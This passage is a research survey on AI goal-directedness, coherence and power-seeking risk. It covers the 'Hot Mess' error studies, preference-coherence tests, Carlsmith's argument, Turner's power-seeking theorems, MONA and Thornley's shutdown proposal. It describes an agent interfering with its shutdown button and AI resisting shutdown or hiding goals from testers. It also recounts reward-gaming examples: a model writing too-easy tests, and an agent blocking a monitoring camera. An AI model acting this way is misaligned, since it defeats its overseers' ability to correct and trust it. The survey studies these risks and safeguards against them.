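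Rajcic and Søgaard argue that examining a system's internals is not enough to determine its goals, because different internal mechanisms can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. A classifier trained to identify a network's task from its raw weights did no better than chance.

That experiment shows less than they suggest. A network can do the same job with its units in a different order, so a goal is particularly hard to find in raw weights. Arghal and colleagues probed the activity of a single model while it was working and recovered a good deal of information. The objection about precise goals is stronger, and it also applies to Shah's definition.

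Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. They accept that such scores can be useful. For the question of competence without rationality, it may be enough that one clearly stated goal predicts a system's behaviour across many situations, even if a slightly different goal would predict it equally well. But a score means little unless the reader knows which goal and situations were used to calculate it.

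### Consistent and scattered errors

Other researchers have asked whether a model's mistakes follow a pattern. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, had models answer the same questions many times and split their errors into two parts. Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. If error means the average squared distance from the right answer, then

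error = bias² + variance.

Suppose the right answer is 10, and three models each try four times:

| Answers | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance / error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 12, 12, 12 | 12 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 8, 12, 8, 12 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 10, 14, 10, 14 | 12 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0.5 |

Hägele and colleagues call the last column error-incoherence. It does not measure whether preferences are circular or incomplete. It also doesn't depend on the size of the errors, so the first two models differ as much as possible in error-incoherence even though they are equally inaccurate.

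The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models in the summer of 2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, software repairs, and questions about how a model would behave in situations relevant to safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities instead of distances. For software repairs, they recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed.

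In every setting, error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning or the number of actions. This could be because models think longer about hard questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared answers to the same question that used more reasoning than usual with those that used less. The longer answers had considerably higher error-incoherence, although the two groups were about equally accurate.

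*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for this comparison. A long argument could make several answers to a question look plausible, while a short one may support only one or two. Longer reasoning would then go with more varied answers because of the questions, whichever model answered them. The correlation still holds, but it is unclear whether it is evidence about the models themselves.

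Averaging several of o4-mini's answers to each science question reduced variance in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. Giving models a larger reasoning budget also lowered error-incoherence slightly, except in Claude Sonnet 4. Averaging is less practical for an agent acting in the world, because it often can't undo an action and try again.

The effect of model size was mixed. On general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently when the questions were easy, but on the hardest questions their error-incoherence stayed the same or rose. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, bias shrank faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

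RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, replied that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, error-incoherence fell with size on four of five groups of questions. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the "Hot Mess" researchers, answered that intelligence and error-incoherence rose together in two of the three main comparisons. One of those two was the imitation task, and the other was a survey in which people judged how intelligent and how coherent various animals, humans, organisations and AI models were. Only the third comparison tested existing language models, and its results were mixed.

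### What scattered errors say about goals

Hägele and colleagues took high error-incoherence as a sign that future failures would look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. However, an error-incoherence score doesn't show whether an agent is pursuing a goal, or which one. An archer whose arrows land all around the bullseye is obviously aiming at it, though nearly all of her error is variance. A second archer aims at the same bullseye with a bent sight, so his arrows all land to the left and nearly all of his error is bias. A third archer, who deliberately shoots at the next target along, would get the same score as the second.

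RobertM similarly argues that the small networks in the imitation task had more bias because they couldn't follow the program, not because they were pursuing a different goal. He also observes that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be extremely accurate but still have an error-incoherence of nearly 1.

Sohl-Dickstein replied that the measure concerns the type of error, not its frequency. If a model with mostly random errors pursued a goal nobody had trained it to pursue, he would expect that goal to change from one attempt to the next. That inference is reasonable when pursuing a wrong goal would change the model's answers. But a model with a hidden goal of promoting some company would probably answer chemistry questions like any other model, so its scattered chemistry mistakes would not be evidence about that goal or about whether it was trying to answer correctly.

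A low error-incoherence score also doesn't show that a model is rational. In *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, Kinne (2026) worries about systems whose answers stay consistent but gradually stop matching the facts. The learner that became increasingly sure a fair coin was biased had this problem. If it always predicted 60% heads, all of its error would be bias, and its error-incoherence would be 0. Kinne accepts that answers vary more on complex tasks, but thinks the researchers' measurements don't justify calling this incoherence.

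One of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused much confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The team then revised its summary of the study to say that the measure concerns only the make-up of errors. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure still groups together failures with different causes and remedies.

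### Do language models have coherent preferences?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model's preferences are consistent with one another, which is a separate question from whether it gives the same answer twice. They asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the right to own property. They asked about each pair several times, in both orders, to find how often a model chose each outcome.

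They then looked for cycles in the models' preferences, like the traveller's among her three cities. If a model chose by flipping a coin, three outcomes would form a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. More capable models had fewer cycles and chose more decisively.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether a utility function could summarise each model's choices. They gave each outcome *x* an average utility *μ*(*x*) and a spread *σ*(*x*), to allow for some randomness. The chance that a model chooses *x* over *y* is then

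Φ[(*μ*(*x*) − *μ*(*y*)) / √(*σ*(*x*)² + *σ*(*y*)²)],

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If *x* has an average utility of 1, *y* has 0, and both have a spread of 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 92% of the time. Utilities of this kind fitted the choices of larger models better.

Greater decisiveness is weak evidence that a model's preferences are complete, so it only weakly supports the convergent rationality thesis for that standard of rationality. The instructions allowed only "A" or "B" as answers, which left models no way to express Thornley's preferential gaps. Someone with no preference between the Fabergé egg and the wedding album would still have to name one, and if she always named the egg, she would seem to have a firm preference. Mazeika and colleagues themselves call decisiveness only a proxy for completeness.

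Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether such preferences survive small changes to the options. They took outcomes from the same list and had a language model write six variations on each, three better and three worse, to form a seven-step ladder. After another model checked the order of the steps, they kept 100 ladders. They compared every step with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each.

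If a model prefers A to B, and an improved A to the original, it should also prefer the improved A to B. So as an outcome gets better, a model should choose it at least as often over any fixed alternative. A model that chose successively better versions 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% of the time would pass this test. If the fifth figure were 48%, it would fail, because it would have chosen the fifth version less often than the fourth.

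Each model had 3,000 such sequences. The share that passed depended on the size of the model and on whether it reasoned before choosing:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Reasoning made every model more coherent, but the largest model was less coherent than the middle one both with and without it. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that earlier work overstated how coherent language models are, and that greater capability doesn't automatically make a model more coherent.

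The test is strict, since a single dip among seven steps counts as a failure. It can also be too easy. An outcome that lost every comparison, however much it improved, would pass because its share of choices never fell. The correct order of each ladder also depends partly on what another model rated as better.

The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Three outcomes drawn at random from a list of 500 are usually quite different, so even a rough sense of their value will produce few cycles. Neighbouring steps on a ladder are close together, so small inconsistencies show up there. Large language models may therefore have preferences that are consistent between very different outcomes but unreliable between similar ones.

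The largest model in the family was not the most coherent, which gives Krueger some support. His opponents also have some support, because reasoning usually makes models more competent, and it made every one of these models more coherent. Both studies rely on models' questionnaire choices, and a model may act differently when it has a task to do.

Both tests also cover only part of what coherence requires. A model could rank all 500 outcomes without a cycle and still misjudge gambles or be time-inconsistent. Earlier experiments on economic rationality asked models to divide a budget among several options. Mazeika and colleagues report that models can act rationally in these tasks, but note that the tasks involved only a few narrow choices.

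### Consistency and success on longer tasks

Some evidence suggests that models do better when they behave consistently. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared repeated runs of agents that complete tasks by calling software tools. In ten runs of the same task, an agent typically used 1.6 to 3.3 different sequences of tools. Consistency was associated with correctness, with a difference of 0.81 standard deviations, which is large by the usual conventions. This may be partly because a task often has few right solutions and many wrong ones, so agents that succeed tend to resemble each other. The association doesn't show that making an agent more consistent would make it more successful.

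The clearest recent measurements are of competence. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR reported that the best model's time horizon was about an hour on its tasks, most of which involve software, and that time horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Later models have time horizons of many hours.

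These figures are compatible with Hägele and colleagues' finding that errors become more scattered as tasks get longer, though the two may seem to conflict. A commenter on RobertM's post thought it ridiculous to suggest that agents might become less coherent as they become more capable, when the industry is so eager to do well on METR's benchmark. Suppose an older model has an error of 0.4 on some task, half of it variance, and a newer one has an error of 0.05, 90% of it variance. Error-incoherence, the share of error that is variance, has risen from 0.5 to 0.9, but variance itself has fallen from 0.2 to 0.045, and the newer model is more reliable by any ordinary standard.

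METR's figures imply a limit on how much random error today's models can make without correcting it. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, and a single uncorrected mistake ruins it. To succeed half the time, an agent would need about a 99.93% chance of getting each step right. Hägele and colleagues note that variance normally builds up over a sequence of actions unless something corrects it. So agents that complete tasks lasting many hours must either make very few serious mistakes or notice and fix many of them.

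An agent that repairs its mistakes has to keep comparing its results with its goal, and that goal will usually predict its next action better than a list of its past actions would. Success on long and varied tasks is therefore some evidence of goal-directedness as well as competence. But an agent can succeed at such tasks and still have the uneven preferences that Ajayi and colleagues found, because repairing a program rarely requires comparing the repair with unrelated outcomes.

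## Which of the two notions risk arguments need

An agent that completes long and varied tasks despite having inconsistent preferences is close to the kind of system that Krueger thought in 2019 could be catastrophic. The usual argument for catastrophe is that a capable agent with a wrong goal will resist correction and gather resources, because both help it achieve the goal, and that people may be unable to stop it. Whether this applies to Krueger's agent depends on how much rationality the argument assumes.

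Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, divides the argument into six claims about the world by 2070:

1. It will be possible and affordable to build AI systems that have advanced capabilities, make plans and understand how power works.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but still look attractive to use.
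4. Some systems in use will seek power in ways that do great damage, such as more than a trillion dollars' worth in total.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith put the chance of all six at about 5% in 2021 and at more than 10% a year later.

Some of these claims concern technology and economics. The part of the argument that concerns the agent itself has its own steps, and they require different things of it:

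| Step | What it requires of the agent |
|---|---|
| The agent pursues a goal in situations nobody prepared it for | Goal-directedness |
| The goal is not the one its makers intended | A goal of some kind |
| Resources and continued operation would help it achieve the goal | Nothing, since this depends on the goal and the world |
| The agent works this out and acts on it | Means-end reasoning, and fairly accurate beliefs about people and power |
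| Harm to people does not put it off | Certain values, however well it reasons |
| It succeeds although people try to stop it | Competence |

None of the steps requires complete or transitive preferences. For example, the traveller who paid to go in circles would still resist anyone who tried to take her money, because she needs it for taxis.

Risk arguments don't need time consistency either. An agent like Lattimore and Hutter's, which never collected its reward, might gather resources forever without using them, but the people it took them from would still have lost them. The length of the agent's horizon matters more, because an agent that cares only about the next second has no reason to start a plan that pays off in a year.

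The means-end reasoning can be quite basic. In Stuart Russell's example, a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. A robot that couldn't work this out would probably struggle to fetch coffee anyway. Some systems learn to gather resources without any obvious reasoning. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two simulated teams to play hide and seek. The players were rewarded only for staying hidden or for seeing the other team, but they learned to grab blocks and ramps and lock them in place. It is unclear how much planning they did.

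### What counts as planning

Carlsmith's argument concerns agents that engage in "agentic planning", which means using a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. His standard examples are human, such as planning a trip from New York to San Francisco or working out the safest way to cut down a tree.

Carlsmith does not assume that the agent maximises expected utility or stores its objectives as a function. Its objectives need not be simple, long-term or the same in all circumstances, and it need not plan all the time. It only has to do something close enough to planning for us to predict its behaviour on that basis.

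This resembles Shah's definition of goal-directedness, which also relies on prediction, but Carlsmith focuses more on how the system chooses its actions. AlphaZero qualifies because it uses a model of the game to select moves. Thermostats, forest fires and robots that twitch at random do not qualify. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request doesn't qualify either, unless it writes the plan to promote its own objectives.

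Carlsmith's argument requires an agent that has "strategic awareness" as well as the ability to plan, meaning that its model of the world fairly accurately represents what would happen if it gained or lost power. The agent should be able to answer a question like "what would happen if I tried to stop people from turning me off?" about as well as a person could. AlphaGo doesn't meet this condition because its model covers only the Go board. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) links this condition to a related one, which is that some systems will know they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

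Strategic awareness requires sound beliefs, but only about a limited subject. A trading system could be strategically aware even if it couldn't conceive of certain explanations for share prices, but not if it couldn't conceive of people switching it off, however well it understood everything else. So we can't tell how dangerous Krueger's restricted learner would be until we know which hypotheses it lacks.

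Finally, the agent must have advanced capabilities, meaning that it outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. Carlsmith, like Krueger, doesn't require it to outperform them at everything. His argument therefore relies heavily on goal-directedness and competence, but only a little on what people call rationality.

### Wanting power enough to do harm

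The step about harm to people is easy to overlook. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that writers often move too quickly from claiming that power would help an agent to claiming that the agent will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that agents will pursue power so far that humanity permanently loses control.

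The goal must therefore be badly wrong. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would have a wrong goal, but nobody would expect it to overthrow a government. Thorstad doubts that modern systems' goals will be wrong enough. He told the language model GPT-4o to imagine being superintelligent with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and explained why that would be wrong.

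The answer shows that the model can recognise a terrible plan. It is weaker evidence of what a model would do during a long task, because models don't always act on what they write, as Gemini 1.5 Pro showed when measuring blocks.

Thorstad's point about values still seems right, and more rationality wouldn't remove the gap. A perfectly rational agent would leave people in charge if it cared about them enough, and an agent with muddled preferences might care about them too little.

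### Agents that don't choose the best option

Several researchers have tried to prove that most goals give an agent a reason to seek power. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues showed that in certain simple environments, the best policy for most reward functions keeps options open and avoids shutdown. But no real system follows the best possible policy. Turner later wrote that he had been seriously wrong to dismiss a warning that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided.

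Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption that the agent chooses the best option. In their example from the video game Pac-Man, a ghost kills the player immediately if he goes left, but he can reach either a cherry or an apple if he goes right.

Suppose we pick one of the three outcomes at random, give it a utility of 1, and give the other two a utility of 0. An agent that maximises utility goes left only if we picked death, so it goes right in two of the three cases.

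Now consider a noisier agent that uses a rule called softmax. It chooses each outcome with a probability proportional to e^*u*, where *u* is the outcome's utility and e is about 2.718. If the cherry has the utility of 1, the chance that the agent goes right is

(e + 1) / (e + 1 + 1) ≈ 0.79.

If death has it, the chance is 2 / (e + 2) ≈ 0.42. A third agent ignores utility and picks one of the three outcomes at random.

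| Outcome with a utility of 1 | Maximiser | Softmax agent's chance of going right | Random agent's chance of going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | Goes left | 0.42 | 0.67 |
| Cherry | Goes right | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Apple | Goes right | 0.79 | 0.67 |

The softmax agent gets its favourite outcome only 58% of the time, so it isn't very good at pursuing its goal. But like the maximiser, it is more likely to go right than left in two of the three cases.

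The general result concerns any decision procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a utility function. Turner and Tadepalli call a procedure retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if we can rearrange any setting that favours the first set so that it favours the second. In the Pac-Man example, if death has a utility of 1, we can swap its utility with the cherry's or the apple's. Either swap makes survival more likely than death.

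Suppose there are always *n* such swaps, and swaps from different settings never produce the same result. Then at least *n* times as many rearrangements of a setting favour the second set as favour the first, because each setting that favours death has *n* partners that favour survival, and no two settings share a partner. If survival offered 500 times as many outcomes as death, at least 500 times as many rearrangements would favour it.

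This covers some very poor decision-makers. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, which we can arrange in six ways. An agent that always picks the worst outcome survives in four of them, as does a maximiser. An agent that picks at random among outcomes worth at least 3 is certain to survive in two arrangements and has an even chance in the other four.

The setting doesn't have to be a utility function. In one of Turner and Tadepalli's examples, a program's setting is a number from 1 to 6. The program chooses death if the number is 1 and survival otherwise. The result doesn't cover a program that always chooses death, because changing its setting wouldn't change its choice.

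So this result doesn't require coherent preferences. It doesn't require goal-directedness either, since the random agent has no goal and still goes right two times out of three. That also limits how worrying the result can be, because the random agent tends to stay alive but could do nothing to protect itself if someone wanted to switch it off.

### Why competence makes the difference

Turner and Tadepalli show why competence matters with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a difficult video game in which the player avoids traps and collects items such as keys and swords. Suppose a learning algorithm gets its reward at the end, based on which items it has. The first room has a key, but the sword is elsewhere.

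An early algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards could make it leave. An algorithm that can explore a few more rooms might stay in the first room if the key is worth more than the sword. Swapping their values would then make it go and get the sword, so it is retargetable, unlike DQN.

Turner and Tadepalli expect more capable algorithms to generally be more retargetable, because a useful algorithm is one that people can direct at many different tasks. They think the agents of 2022 didn't resist shutdown because they couldn't take the necessary actions, even though resisting would often have served the goals people gave them. On this account, a system becomes dangerous by becoming more competent, even if its preferences become no more coherent.

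The result also depends on what the agent is choosing between. Suppose the player in *Montezuma's Revenge* has five possible actions and will die unless he climbs down a ladder. An agent that chooses actions for the outcomes they lead to will usually climb down, because a living player can reach far more outcomes. But an agent that considers only the immediate reward for each action will favour one of the other four under most reward functions, and the player will die. Turner and Tadepalli consider the second type of agent less worrying, but also less useful.

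### What the theorems leave out

In these theorems, a claim about what "most" goals favour is a claim about most rearrangements of a goal. It doesn't show which goals training is likely to produce. Thorstad gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her. If blackmail and murder were added to his options, most rearrangements would favour a crime. But adding them doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime, because his values came from his upbringing and were not assigned at random.

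Turner and Tadepalli's case for danger relies on a guess, which they label as speculation, that training with different reward functions would give an advanced system different internal goals. Even if they are right, developers don't choose reward functions by shuffling the rewards for different outcomes.

Thorstad has another objection, which he calls the Dreamland Problem. Suppose we replace the single state in which an agent is off with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different numbers of sheep. The agent can move freely between these states but can never leave the network. If the network is large enough, the 2021 theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it over staying in the world.

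If that prediction is good, people can easily get rid of a dangerous agent. If it isn't, because a clever agent would see that Dreamland is much like being off, then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do. Thorstad directs this objection at the 2021 theorem but expects many of his points to apply to its successors. This one seems to, because the Pac-Man result also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If we counted ten different ways of being killed by the ghost as separate outcomes, death would be the larger set.

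The theorems also use "power" in a broad sense, as an agent's ability to achieve whatever goals it might have. An agent could seek this kind of power to save whales or help people, and keeping its own options open need not reduce anyone else's.

Critics have noted that the 2021 theorems generally don't apply to environments that involve chance, or to situations where the agent can undo its action. Turner and Tadepalli's version is broader, but they could not see how to apply it to agents that observe only part of a world with infinitely many states.

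Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to state the idea more generally. He models a rational agent as one that maximises expected utility, which he admits is a substantial assumption. He doubts the usual defence, that optimisation will eliminate agents that others can exploit. He concludes that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. However, we often can't rank an agent's options by how much power they offer without knowing what the agent wants.

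Tarsney thinks the idea predicts more about agents that have a good chance of getting absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that could bring about any outcome would do at least as well by its own standards as it could from any other position, so we can see why it might want that power without knowing its goal. The formal argument is therefore most useful for extremely capable agents in unusually favourable situations.

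Tarsney's proofs assume more rationality than the informal argument does. This is common in mathematical work, since maximisers are easier to reason about. The assumption doesn't mean that an agent has to be a maximiser to resist shutdown.

### Grey goo

Krueger thought that a flawed planner could be dangerous, and that even a system that was simply a very good replicator could be catastrophic. He imagined a "grey goo" that can turn any matter on Earth into copies of itself and duplicates itself once a minute. Ignoring the problem of transport, he estimated that it would consume the planet in less than a day. A single gram that doubled every minute would reach the mass of the Earth in about an hour and a half.

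The goo has no beliefs, and no preferences that could be coherent or incoherent. It probably isn't goal-directed in Shah's sense either, since it would keep copying itself in the same way even if circumstances changed and that no longer worked. Like the tic-tac-toe table, it does one thing extremely well without adapting.

Shah did not deny that such a thing would be dangerous, but replied that AI researchers are trying to make systems more intelligent, not to make them replicate as fast as possible, so intelligence is the main thing to worry about. He said that many things could outcompete humanity, but that this wouldn't change what he did unless someone named a specific one that was likely to exist. He compared Krueger's point to the possibility that aliens once buried a weapon on Earth that will explode tomorrow, though he granted that Krueger's was less absurd.

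Krueger answered that people are trying to make systems as competitive as possible at narrow, profitable tasks. He was also somewhat worried that AI systems working freely in the world might create replicators by accident, and that people might not notice quickly enough. He thought this should make people more cautious, especially about systems that seem harmless.

Shah seems right that grey goo gives researchers little to work on. But his reply doesn't apply to Krueger's more realistic example, a system with serious flaws that thinks much faster than people and is very good at strategy. Companies have obvious reasons to build a system like that, and it can meet Carlsmith's conditions despite its flaws.

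Carlsmith's argument doesn't cover grey goo itself. Carlsmith notes that pathogens, computer viruses and grey goo are closer to his worry than a nuclear accident is, because they all spread, but that they lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence. An agent that is trying to keep power can respond when people try to stop it, so people need different defences against it than against something that only spreads. Evidence that a system isn't goal-directed would rule out power-seeking but not uncontrolled spread.

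### Accidents or the pursuit of a wrong goal

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) argued that the usual fear about misaligned AI rests on a hidden assumption that a superintelligent system will also be "supercoherent" and single-mindedly pursue one goal. He observed that humans are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they often undermine themselves and change their objectives.

This idea lay behind the later "Hot Mess" study and its forecast of industrial accidents. Hägele and colleagues give the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down.

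Carlsmith also contrasts accidents, such as a nuclear meltdown, with an agent that seeks power. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't *trying* to spread. He compares the behaviour that worries him to an employee stealing from a company, rather than to one giving a bad presentation. The thief is competent and will hide the theft.

Besides their experiments, Hägele and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect accidents. A language model producing text moves through an enormous space of possible internal states, and only a tiny fraction of the systems that could move through such a space steadily pursue one fixed objective. Developers therefore shouldn't expect to get such a system without considerable effort.

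RobertM objects in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* that developers are making exactly that effort. He also quotes Claude's reply that the same reasoning would rule out almost every interesting ability. Systems that write grammatical English are also a tiny share of all possible systems, but language models write it because people trained them to.

The forecast concerns goals that nobody trained a system to pursue, and Hägele and colleagues point out an important exception. If developers reward the wrong thing, a more capable system will get better at pursuing it, and the researchers worry that such errors will come to dominate as the other kinds shrink. They believe their own tasks had no serious problem of this sort, so their experiments provide little evidence about it. But the usual argument for catastrophe works just as well if the wrong goal came from a badly chosen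 reward.

RobertM adds that the study more or less assumes that systems won't deceive their testers. A system hiding its goal would look friendly and inconsistent while testers were measuring it. One of the researchers replied that some of their writing had overstated what the results imply for alignment, especially of superintelligent systems.

A commenter on RobertM's post gave the best defence of the forecast. If a model's general skills carry over to new situations better than its training about what to aim for, it should fail consistently, because a skilled agent with a wrong goal will keep choosing whatever serves that goal. An agent that picked a new goal at random every day would achieve very little. Scattered failures are therefore some evidence that a model doesn't combine great skill with a wrong goal. The commenter called this evidence extremely weak and thought the study should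 have presented it that way.

Even this has exceptions. Another commenter pointed out that the best strategy in many games is to be unpredictable. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player chooses at random each time, so she would look very incoherent on a measure based on variation. A third suggested that a more intelligent agent might waste a lot of effort on internal conflict and still permanently overpower a less intelligent one that wasted none.

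The argument for catastrophe depends on how many failures are dangerous. The forecast may well be right that most are harmless muddles, but that proportion doesn't settle the number. Suppose AI systems fail at 1% of a million tasks, and 99% of those failures are muddles. In the other 100 cases, a system competently pursued something nobody wanted. How much those cases matter depends on what the systems could do, and on whether they could keep people from correcting them afterwards.

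### Short horizons as a safeguard

If an agent needs some foresight to see the value of power, developers might make it safer by limiting its foresight. Google DeepMind researchers, including Shah, tested a version of this idea in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval".

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action for later rewards, so a system can learn a series of steps that ends in an undeserved reward, even if no human could see what the early steps were for. Under MONA, an action gets credit only for its immediate reward and for how useful an overseer judges it to be for the future. The overseer looks ahead so that the system has no incentive to make its own long-term plans.

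In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program itself, and it was rewarded if the program passed. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were too easy. With MONA it did not, because an easy test earned no credit for the later success. In another experiment, an agent in a small simulated world was supposed to push a single box into a hole while a camera monitored it. With ordinary training, it learned to block the camera with one box so that it could push in more, which MONA also prevented.

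MONA doesn't prevent a system from cheating in a single step. Another drawback is that the system won't learn a good long-term plan if the overseer can't see the point of the early steps. Turner and Tadepalli described this trade-off for agents that care only about the reward for each action. MONA recovers some of the lost usefulness, but only as much as the overseer's foresight allows.

Shah and Krueger would probably agree that a system trained this way is safer because it gains nothing from long-term schemes, even if they disagreed about whether it is rational.

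### Gaps in preferences as a safeguard

Thornley proposes leaving an agent's preferences incomplete. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), he proves that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocent will often try to control their own shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. He also proves that more patient agents will give up more, which is another reason to think short horizons are safer.

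He suggests training agents to have no preference between lives of different lengths, while still having ordinary preferences between lives of the same length. Suppose an agent collects coins, and its user may shut it down at step 5 or let it run until step 10. The agent could spend one coin to make an early shutdown less likely:

| | Shutdown at step 5 | Shutdown at step 10 | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|
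| Leave the button alone | 50% chance, 3 coins | 50% chance, 6 coins | 4.5 |
| Interfere with the button | 10% chance, 2 coins | 90% chance, 5 coins | 4.7 |

An agent that maximises its expected number of coins will interfere with the shutdown button. Thornley's agent leaves the button alone because it compares only lives of the same length. If shutdown comes at step 5, it prefers the 3 coins it gets by leaving the button alone to the 2 it gets by interfering. If shutdown comes at step 10, it prefers 6 coins to 5 for the same reason. Interfering makes things worse in both cases, and the agent doesn't count a longer life as compensation.

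This agent has goals and can be very good at collecting coins. Its preferences violate the completeness axiom, so by one standard it isn't fully rational. This violation is also why it lets people switch it off.

Thornley and colleagues tried to train such agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* (2024). The agents collected coins on small grids and could press a button to delay shutdown. Over a series of attempts, an agent's reward shrank if it kept choosing the same length of life, so it did best by varying the length at random and collecting as many coins as it could within each. The agents learned to do both. This is encouraging, but the agents were very simple. Random choices between short and long lives also don't prove that an agent would refuse to give anything up for a longer one.

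### Whether the safeguards would last

If the convergent rationality thesis is true, both safeguards may weaken as systems improve. Krueger mainly had in mind a system that begins to regard itself as an agent, rather than one that deliberately defeats its restrictions. Once a system begins to regard itself that way, the safeguard has already failed, even if the system hasn't tried anything yet.

Short horizons seem the more fragile of the two. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, short-sighted learners began acting as though later rewards mattered once the researchers added a second process that selected among them. Something similar could happen if a company trained many models with MONA and kept whichever earned the most over a month. The company would also have a commercial reason to drop the restriction, since customers want systems that can carry out long projects. Carlsmith considers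 usefulness the main reason to expect people to build planning agents.

Thornley showed that an agent can have gaps in its preferences without being exploitable, which removes one reason to fill them. But Wentworth and Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that an agent with incomplete preferences may benefit from committing in advance to choices that fill the gaps. Whether Thornley's agent would do so depends on whether it can gain anything, by its own standards, from a commitment that changes how long it is likely to live. He designed its preferences so that a longer life never counts as a gain in itself, but his experiments were too simple to test whether a capable agent would keep those preferences.
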